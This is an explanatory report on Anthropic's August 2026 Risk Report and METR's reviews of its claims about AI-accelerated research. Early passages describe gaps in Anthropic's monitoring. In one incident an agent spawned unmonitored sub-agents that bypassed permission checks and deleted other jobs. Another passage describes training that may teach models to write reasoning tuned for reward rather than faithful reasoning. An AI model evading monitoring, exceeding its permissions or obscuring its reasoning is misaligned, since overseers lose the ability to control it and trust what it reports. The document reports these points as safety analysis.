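Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Attackers would presumably want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. In August, Anthropic still protected the weights at a level called ASL-3, and according to Mowshowitz, the company considered attacks by nation states to be beyond the scope of those protections. He thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2.

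Anthropic had made more progress on logging and checking the work of its AI systems, an effort it calls "eyes on everything". One Claude model read the written reasoning of models used by most of its staff. A second read a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an action with serious consequences. Further automated steps filtered out false alarms, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that the filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real problems.

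Anthropic admitted that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees", or all work on computing clusters with very sensitive resources. In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or permission checks because of old instructions. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident.

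Anthropic already had methods in regular use for alignment assessments. In the misalignment section, it cites its assessment as one reason to think that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. But it had also damaged one of its sources of evidence, the models' written reasoning. During training, the part of the system that calculated rewards could sometimes see this reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that earns a high score, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic estimates that the reasoning was visible in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believed this had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

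The remaining goal was for Anthropic's own testers to outdo its bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute seemed to Mowshowitz to be much better at finding new ones than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic's goal didn't compare its testers with the institute, so they could meet the goal and still be behind the institute. But the result doesn't suggest that Anthropic's testers were already exceptional.

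Anthropic believed it had not yet reached the threshold, so by its own reckoning it had not missed a deadline. But its judgement about the pace of progress also determined how urgent the work on safeguards was. With an estimate so close to two, it would have made sense to treat the safeguards as nearly due.

Mowshowitz objected that even the complete set would address only some of the dangers Anthropic had listed. Very good security would prevent theft and perhaps some misuse by insiders, but it would not stop a company or government from using a model to gain too much power. It also would not give the rest of the world more time to adapt to rapid progress.

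### From "very low" to "low"

The rating for automated research rose in August, which means three of the four categories got worse. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists only two, misalignment and known weapons, and describes automated research as unchanged.

SiliconANGLE reports a change from "very low" to "low" for what it calls "Threat Model 2". Anthropic's second autonomy threat model is automated research, but SiliconANGLE describes a model that tampers with an organisation's systems, which is the misalignment category. It attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, which also belong to misalignment. Someone who looked up the number in Anthropic's report could therefore reach the right conclusion about automated research from a passage about misalignment.

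Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, so it's difficult to say how much worse "low" is than "very low". A higher rating can mean that Anthropic thinks the danger has grown, or only that Anthropic has become less certain. The misalignment rating rose mostly because of uncertainty, since Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Both explanations fit the rating for automated research, because the models had become much more capable since Opus 4.6 and the tests had become less able to show what the models couldn't do. Mowshowitz thought "low" was reasonable on Anthropic's definitions, but expected the risk to rise fast.

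## What had METR said about the previous report?

In May 2026, METR published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it.

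### The February argument

Anthropic spent five pages on automated research, compared with 45 on sabotage. It gave automated research its lowest risk rating, even though its "best working guess" was that this danger was the most likely to transform the world, because it thought the danger was still some way off. It believed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to doing all the work needed to advance a key field. It treated AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understood AI research best. It compared the model with an entry-level researcher, since a model that can't do the most junior job can't do all the work in a field.

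The test results gave this only limited support. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software engineering problems. On most tasks in one of Anthropic's own suites, which involved improving machine-learning code, the model did about as well as the tests could measure. A second suite used scaled-down versions of Anthropic researchers' projects. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on this suite would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The suite's designer chose 0.6 by judgement, so a score just above it doesn't prove that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, but it meant Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule that out.

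Anthropic therefore had to rely on the survey, which asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They thought it had "raw power" but lacked taste and was bad at revising its plans when it learned something new.

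The same staff estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or double. Anthropic called these figures more modest than those from earlier surveys of its heaviest users. It also estimated that its models' progress had been "relatively steady" for about a year, but said it had low confidence in this.

### Problems with the survey

METR graded each objection in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical issues, which it defined as those that would have made it significantly disagree with Anthropic's conclusion. It originally had five significant objections and four minor ones, and seven of the nine concerned the survey.

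One significant problem was that the answer options were too coarse. The most sceptical option available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw a 0.1% chance would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 people had picked this answer straight away, Anthropic could not have told how unlikely they thought a replacement was.

Anthropic did have some margin for error, because replacing a junior researcher is a long way from causing a catastrophe. Even a 45% chance of replacing one could be compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe. But to rely on that margin, Anthropic would have had to make a case for how large it was, and the survey doesn't help with that.

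METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged staff to understate what the model could do. Staff could see from the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, the next safety level above the one Anthropic was using. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An employee who was unsure could easily have guessed which answer the company expected. METR had no objection to telling staff what the survey was for, and graded the wording as a minor issue.

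Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, while others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR was concerned that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the exchanges but found no sign of strong pressure in them, so it graded the concern as minor too.

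The follow-up could also bias the result without any pressure. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other 11 had misread the question and wrongly ticked "unlikely", nobody would have found out. So the procedure could correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. METR thought Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR graded the miscount as significant. A single response makes little difference to the total, but "none of the participants" sounds much more decisive than the result was. The February section doesn't mention that five people first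 answered differently, although Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card.

METR considered the small sample only a minor issue. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model would probably be able to replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A larger survey would make that less likely, but asking 500 people the same coarse question would still not show whether they put the probability at 45% or 0.1%.

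METR's remaining objection was that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, which a better-designed survey would not have fixed. METR had run randomised trials with software developers, in which chance decided which tasks they could use AI for, so the researchers could measure the effect rather than ask about it. From that experience, METR doubted that Anthropic's staff were calibrated, meaning that things they called 10% likely would happen about 10% of the time. It especially doubted people's estimates of the most a model could do with the best tools when they had spent little time with it. Some of Anthropic's respondents had used versions of Opus 4.6 other than the final one.

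METR graded this objection as significant and seems to have kept to it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR treated informal polls of Anthropic's staff that autumn as very loose evidence. The objection applies equally to alarming and reassuring answers. If staff can't reliably say whether a model could replace a colleague, their belief that it doubled their productivity is weak evidence too.

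### Acceleration before full automation

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR's most important objection was that AI could dramatically speed up progress without full automation, and that this could lead to the same dangers. As an example, it imagined AI systems that did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people decided only the overall direction of research. Progress could then be massively faster, even though the systems could not replace the people in charge.

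METR assessed five of Anthropic's main claims. It agreed with four, but was "uncertain" about the claim that a lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

Anthropic's policy supported METR on this point. The 24 February version already defined the threshold by pace, but the survey still used the old criterion, whether a model could replace junior staff. Anthropic's only direct evidence on pace was its low-confidence estimate that progress had been steady. The productivity figures were relevant, but they measured the researchers' output rather than the models' progress.

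METR also objected to Anthropic using AI research as a proxy for every other field. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would become dangerous first, but wanted an explicit argument. If AI could automate some kind of weapons research earlier, a model's weakness at AI research wouldn't show that it was safe. METR suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields, running trials in those fields, or asking experts who had tried to automate their own work. Simple benchmarks would be enough if the models were still very weak in a field. METR didn't investigate the question in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

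### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted the "very low" rating mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 on its own software tasks and considered early results from MirrorCode, another measure of the model's abilities. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

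Anthropic privately gave METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model, and results on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found this useful but not enough by itself. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and, if the answers had been inadequate, upgraded some of its objections to critical.

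For Opus 4.6, the outside evidence was fairly strong. Many people had access to the model and good reasons to automate their own research with it, and a success would have been hard to hide. But METR reached its verdict with hindsight, while Anthropic had to judge the risk in February from the evidence it had then.

Public experience is also much less informative about acceleration inside Anthropic. If Opus 4.6 had made the company's research 50% faster, its customers would not necessarily have noticed. The public has no experience with a model like Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its own staff, so the evidence that reassured METR in May would be missing for the most important model in the August report.

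METR's agreement was already out of date in one respect when it appeared. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models but explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

### The original and updated reviews

METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions. In the original, METR assessed the report as it stood that day, and in the updated version it assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections. METR had used the same arrangement in March for its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and it reused some private material from that work.

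The first expected correction was to state that one survey respondent had never directly answered the question. The second was to add the word "modest". The survey had asked what Opus 4.6 could do with modest improvements to its scaffolding, but Anthropic's report left the word out, which made the staff's answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one, assuming that Anthropic would make both corrections. The significant issue was its only complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence, so the updated review has no complaints about that. METR kept all its other objections and its overall verdict. It recommends reading the original review, which covers what Anthropic had actually published.

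### What Anthropic changed by August

METR made three recommendations about the survey and one about other kinds of evidence. Its criticisms of the argument also implied two changes. The table compares all six with what Anthropic did in the August report.

| What METR wanted | What Anthropic did in August | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Consider acceleration short of full automation | Assessed whether AI had doubled the pace of progress | Yes |
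| Justify using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Looked at seven other fields, partly through interviews | Partly |
| Report more leading indicators of AI progress | Used the trend in its models' AECI scores | Partly |
| Survey more people, and describe their access to the model | Cited the views of "substantial numbers" of engineers | Unclear |
| Offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let staff give any percentage | No clear evidence of a change | Unclear |
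| Word the survey neutrally | No clear evidence of a change | Unclear |

The clearest improvement in the August report was that it treated the pace of progress as a separate question from whether Anthropic's models could replace its staff. METR had imagined a case in which AI does everything except set the direction of research. That case would now count if it doubled the pace of progress.

It's harder to say whether METR caused this change. Anthropic published its two-condition threshold on 2 April, eight days after METR sent its list of disagreements, but in February the policy already referred to the pace of progress.

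Addressing the objection also made Anthropic's case harder to prove. In February, Anthropic only had to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a junior researcher's job, and it could point to specific things the model did badly. In August, it had to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Some of Anthropic's loss of confidence between the two reports may therefore come from switching to a better but harder question.

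For other fields, Anthropic followed one of METR's suggestions by asking people who worked in them. For robotics, though, it asked one person, and METR had already considered 16 people too few for the survey. The physical bottlenecks Anthropic described partly provide the explicit argument that METR wanted.

The engineers' forecasts that Mowshowitz described in August were less reassuring than the answers to the February survey. The phrase "substantial numbers" doesn't give a sample size or show whether Anthropic had fixed the questions. But METR's worry about the old survey was that it was biased towards reassuring answers, and that bias can't explain why staff had become more impressed.

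As leading indicators, METR had suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance) or spending on the various inputs to AI research, since these might change before better models appear. The AECI is less useful as an early sign because Anthropic can calculate a model's score only once the model exists. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* says that the private version of the August report also contained figures for a leading indicator, from which METR could calculate its own estimate of the speed-up.

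## Where did METR agree with Anthropic, and where did it not?

METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating for the July models, and the two organisations disagreed only narrowly about the acceleration threshold. METR thought it plausible, but not probable, that the models had crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at each organisation leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by 15 July. The disagreement was over how firmly Anthropic could say that they had not.

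### The agreement on low risk

Anthropic rated the risk "low" mainly because its models could not replace its research staff and, in its view, had not doubled the pace of AI progress. METR agreed with the rating but doubted the claim about pace, so its rating has to hold even if the pace had already doubled.

The models' limits are the best support for this conclusion. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Such a model can make a team of researchers much faster, but they still have to choose the goals and catch the mistakes, so they could notice if the work turned dangerous.

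METR had no such tests of Model 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It also could not draw on public experience, as it had with Opus 4.6. METR's agreement about the strongest of the July models therefore depends on information that Anthropic supplied, which is a weaker basis than an independent test. Still, a model that could run a dangerous research programme by itself would probably have left traces in eleven weeks of internal data.

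METR also had the benefit of hindsight, since nearly four months had passed without a catastrophe when it published. But this barely helps to distinguish a 5% chance that the July models would cause a catastrophe in that time from a 1% chance, because the probability of no catastrophe would be 95% in the first case and 99% in the second.

### "Plausible" is not "probable"

On the pace of progress, METR's verdict is very close to what Anthropic had written in the private version of its own report.

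| | Estimated speed-up | Had the models crossed the threshold by 15 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | "less than a factor of 2" | No |
| Anthropic's private report | Just below 2, and more likely too high than too low | "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded 2 |
| METR's review | 1.97, calculated from a leading indicator in the private report | Plausibly, though most of the relevant researchers leaned towards no |

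The leading indicator METR used was 1.5% short of a doubling, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. If models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, speeding up by a factor of 1.97 would mean gaining 19.7 points a year, compared with 20 for a doubling.

But the 1.97 figure comes from one indicator and is not METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in July. Such an indicator can mislead if some of the early gains it measures don't carry through to finished models. Anthropic presumably weighed it against other evidence before deciding that the true figure was probably lower.

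A researcher could lean towards "not crossed" and still find a crossing plausible. To use invented numbers, a researcher's best guess might be a speed-up of 1.8, with about a two-in-three chance that the truth is within 0.3 of that. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this researcher should put the chance of a doubling at about 25%. With the same uncertainty, the chance would be 46% for a best guess of 1.97 and 9% for 1.6. All three researchers would lean against a doubling, but only the one who guessed 1.6 could come close to ruling it out.

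A doubled pace would not be enough to cross the threshold, because AI must also plausibly be a substantial cause. Anthropic conceded quite a lot on this second point in its public report. Zinner quotes the company as fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, but also as calling its models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing through the coverage date".

These statements are compatible. A company might speed up by changing its methods or hiring many people, then keep up the new pace because AI takes over more of the work just as those gains run out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR later described a similar shift. It thought that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had other causes, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. The July cut-off falls between those dates, so it's hard to say how much of the speed-up AI was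 causing then. But the RSP's test is only whether a substantial contribution from AI is plausible, and it would be odd to call the models a "key factor" in the faster pace and then deny that such a contribution is plausible.

The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Each extra requirement makes a crossing less likely. If a researcher put the chance of a doubled pace at 46%, and the chance that a doubled pace would meet the remaining requirements at 70%, the chance of a crossing would be about 32%.

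Whether a chance like that is high enough to justify an early warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missed warning would do five times as much damage as a false alarm, Anthropic should give the warning whenever the chance of a crossing is above one in six. The RSP contains no such rule. It applies when Anthropic determines that it can "observe or expect" a doubling, and people don't normally say they expect something they consider unlikely. Anthropic could therefore have accepted METR's verdict in full and still correctly said, under its own policy, that it had not determined that its models met the threshold. This is a weakness in the policy as much as in the report, because a test meant to give early warning shouldn't require the company to think a crossing is more likely than not.

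### "Less than two" or "roughly two"?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR also criticized the presentation of the speed-up, suggesting that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right to object to the vagueness of the public wording. Speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.97 are both less than two, but they imply very different rates of progress. At 1.1 times the baseline rate, Anthropic would need almost 22 months to make two years' worth of progress. At 1.97 times, it would need just over twelve. Readers could learn very little from the public wording about how much time was left to prepare, although Anthropic had a much more informative estimate in the private version. METR had objected to the same sort of vagueness in May, when a staff survey offered an answer that covered every probability below 50%.

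Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2", left out both its estimate and its uncertainty. Anthropic was unsure whether the pace had doubled, or at least thought a doubling plausible. There is a case for the wording, because Anthropic had to say whether the pace had doubled and this did so directly, while "roughly two" could have left readers unsure whether Anthropic thought it had crossed its own threshold. But it could have written that the speed-up was probably a little under two and might be higher, which would have revealed almost nothing about how it trains its models.

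METR's headline has a milder version of the same problem. The bolded sentence at the top of its review uses the word "plausible" but omits that most of the researchers leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Someone who read only that sentence could easily think that METR believed the models had crossed it and was softening its conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, gave the company's public reply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* quotes McCandlish's post on X, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", and reports that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. The rest of the reported reply concerns the redactions. McCandlish's remark is closer in tone to the private report than to the public one because it treats the size of the speed-up as uncertain, but it doesn't explain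 why the public version was less open about that uncertainty in August.

### How low risk and a crossed threshold can both be true

A risk rating is about the harm that a given set of models might do, while the acceleration threshold is about how quickly better models are arriving and whether AI is the reason. A company can therefore be improving its models very fast while its current ones are still not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

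Anthropic deliberately set the threshold well below the level of acceleration it fears most. If its models had only just crossed the threshold in July, the acceleration would still have been well below that level. So METR could think that the risk was low and that the models might have crossed the threshold, without contradicting itself.

The gap may not last long, though. With the numbers in Anthropic's illustration, the danger range starts at about 3.1 times the baseline pace. If the pace reached double the baseline and then rose steadily, doubling again over the next year, it would reach the danger range in about eight months, or about four if the second doubling took only six months. Anthropic's first two Risk Reports were six months apart, so in the faster case the company could pass the warning line shortly after one report and reach the danger range before the next. If the pace stayed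 at double the baseline, it would not reach the danger range.

Crossing the threshold therefore matters mainly for the models that come after the July ones. Anthropic's low rating depends on the gap between its models' abilities and those of its research staff, and that gap will close sooner if the pace has doubled. The rating also has to hold until the next report, and at double the pace, as much can change in the six months between reports as used to change in a year.

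METR's companion assessment gives some reason to think that the pace could keep rising. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding applies to October, not necessarily to July, but it counts against the hope that a doubled pace would level off by itself.

An "early warning" threshold is useful only if somebody acts when it is crossed. A sceptic might say that the label lets a company off too easily, because the company can acknowledge each crossing and add that the risk is still low. In August, Anthropic was still some way from finishing the four safeguards it had planned to have ready by the threshold. A mistaken "no" about whether the threshold had been crossed would have meant losing time on those safeguards, even though nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

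### What Anthropic could have known in July

METR had access until 29 October, so it saw evidence that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. Judging the report fairly means leaving that evidence out.

Some public evidence in July already pointed to large gains for researchers. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity a week before the cut-off date, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher got done (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed with the estimate. The assumption about the code is easy to challenge, because AI systems can produce a lot of code that a careful engineer would have written in half the space or not at all.

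Even if Kwa was right, a researcher speed-up of two is a long way from doubling the pace of AI progress. The reason appears in a model from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra also works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The model has two steps:

- Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find more efficient methods. If the growth in computing power doesn't speed up, better methods have to make up the whole difference. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to improve their methods about two to three times as fast to double the pace overall.
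- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power stays on its old path, making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the work, and making them three times as fast takes nine times the work.

To double the pace of progress, AI would therefore have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive, and Cotra thinks this multiple rises over time as the easier discoveries run out. Under the same model, if AI doubles what researchers get done, they find better methods about 1.4 times as fast. If methods and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's illustration, the overall pace rises by only about 20%. Kwa's result was a minimum, so the true effect could have been much larger, but the result could not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

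The models' scores were ambiguous too. In July, Anthropic could reasonably read Mythos Preview as a single jump above an otherwise steady trend. Mowshowitz, who was always sceptical of that reading, accepts that the public models alone could support it. The unreleased models that came later fit it badly. As they were added to the data, the estimated speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, to about 1.9 in METR's assessment. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR interpreted the data to fit a conclusion it already held.

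The October figures are some evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in July, but they aren't conclusive. METR's estimate of about 1.9 is an average over roughly a year. Anthropic could have improved its models at a steady 1.9 times the old rate, which would put it just short of a doubling in July. It could also have improved them at 1.6 times the old rate for nine months and 2.8 times for the last three, which gives the same average. In that case, Anthropic would have been right in July about what it had observed, but its assessment would have been badly out of date by the time METR published.

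The later evidence is also more relevant than ordinary hindsight, because Model 2 could not have caused much of the progress that Anthropic had measured by 15 July. Staff had only just begun to use it, so whatever it added to the pace of research would appear in the models they built with it over the following months. The scores available in July mostly reflected help from weaker models, so the autumn results are some of the best evidence about how much the July models could speed up research. Anthropic didn't have those results, but under the RSP it was meant to say what it expected as well as what it had observed. With an estimate just below two and a stronger model newly in use, it had good reason to expect the figure to rise.

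Anthropic has since admitted to a problem of this kind. In October, it warned in its share offering documents that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner reports that on 2 November, three days before METR's review appeared, the company added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards.

Cotra went further than METR. On 6 November she wrote that, based on the policy and the public version of METR's companion assessment, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. This doesn't contradict METR's caution about July, because at that pace of progress a lot could have changed in sixteen weeks. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's answer was wrong at the time.

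METR's criticism of the wording does not depend on what the true pace was in July, because Anthropic knew in August that its answer was a close call. The private version of the August report included the figures behind the 1.97 and Anthropic's statement that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded two.

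## What evidence suggests that progress had doubled?

The main evidence is METR's companion assessment, which estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. There is good evidence that the pace had risen, but it is much less certain that it had doubled, and the share due to AI is mostly METR's judgement.

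### How METR measured the pace

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR's main measurement used the AECI, the index Anthropic had also used in August. Such an index gives each benchmark a difficulty score and each model an ability score, which are set to best fit the models' actual results. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The later trend was about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

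METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released. It placed these on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access to each one.

The unreleased models help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time leap, later models would have stayed above the old trend line but climbed at the old rate, gaining seven or eight points in six months. At the new rate they would have gained about fourteen, and the unreleased models fit that pattern better. According to Mowshowitz, adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

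But there could have been both a jump and a change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. In one version, the scores jump at Mythos and then follow a new trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. In another, the new trend is 1.69 times as steep and starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because staff need time to learn to use a better model and their work needs time to show up in the next one. If either version is right, part of the year's progress came from a single jump, and the lasting pace was somewhat less than double the old one.

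These are rough fits to a published graph, and dprkay still thought that the pace had about doubled by the autumn. But the fits show how much the answer depends on the shape of the trend an analyst allows. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay suspects, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than the same number of separate models would.

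### How uncertain is the estimate?

METR published several ranges, and each covers a different kind of uncertainty.

| Speed-up | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval, allowing for error in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Results under other assumptions about the index's scale |
| 1.4 | Result when METR included models from all developers |
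| About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | METR's overall judgement, which also used evidence it could not publish |

The 95% interval includes two, so the AECI scores can't settle whether the pace had doubled. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. On the same reading, the pace had very likely risen, since even the bottom of the interval is 1.5.

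This confidence depends on the index having a sensible scale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* explains that the interval covers only errors in the scores, not METR's choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Ability has no natural unit, so nobody can check directly whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. If each point near the top were worth only 60% as much as an earlier one, the 29 points gained in the past year would equal about 17 earlier points, and the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to less than 1.2. If later points were worth more, the speed-up would be larger than 1.9. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale the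 hardest part to measure accurately.

dprkay suggests that the index might also tend to produce straight lines. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models with the benchmarks in mind. A steady trend might then partly reflect how fast people produce new tests.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4, which would be well short of Anthropic's threshold. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, which would be a reason to lower the original estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them could understate its progress. That would be a reason to keep the original estimate.

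METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore rests on more than the AECI. Most of the people who worked on the assessment agreed with this judgement. The other evidence can't have been conclusive either, since METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations".

The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had also expected less. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. This could be a reason to lower METR's estimate somewhat, because a surprising result from a noisy measurement is more likely than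 usual to be an overestimate. The forecasters, however, mostly concluded that they had been wrong. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised, thought they should have expected the result.

### Twice as fast as when?

News stories and commentaries disagree about METR's baseline. Bot Mutiny, Mowshowitz and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* give it as March 2024 to October 2025, about nineteen months. Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. Chan and Huamani write that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as "a year ago". The first is the most specific, and the other two probably simplify it.

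The difference matters because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow in the period before late 2025. A short baseline would consist largely of that period and make the later speed-up look bigger. The nineteen-month baseline gives it less weight, but METR still listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

The RSP is stricter than either. It requires the pace to be double the fastest extended rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with an average. If Anthropic's best run of three model generations was just 10% faster than that average, a speed-up of 1.9 over METR's baseline would be about 1.7 over the RSP's. Any help from AI during 2025 would have the opposite effect.

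### How much of the speed-up was due to AI?

METR had Anthropic's internal figures on computing power, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Growth would have had to speed up to explain it, because multiplying computing power by the same factor every year supports only a steady trend.

dprkay found this hard to square with the jump at Mythos Preview, which was much better than Claude Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that Anthropic used about as much computing power for Mythos Preview as the trend from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 implied, and unusually little for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Another is that METR was ruling out computing power only as the cause of the steeper trend, and not as a cause of the jump.

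Even with computing power for training set aside, factors other than AI could explain the acceleration. Anthropic might have hired faster, given its researchers more computing power for experiments, or found a better training method that would have worked just as well without AI help. METR thought such factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%.

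METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one researcher told METR that some experiments never used to happen because coding a single idea could take two days, and that staff now tested far more ideas with AI's help. AI could plausibly speed up research this way without doing any of it independently. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and a third favoured another explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

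Hiring could explain the change only if it had sped up. Anthropic was already hiring during the baseline period, and continuing at the same rate would only have kept progress going. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much, because large teams are inefficient. But this argument assumes the speed-up was as large as METR estimated, and new staff could more easily explain a smaller one.

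AI was still mostly helping people do research rather than replacing them. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that it might soon.

### Does the doubling have to come from AI?

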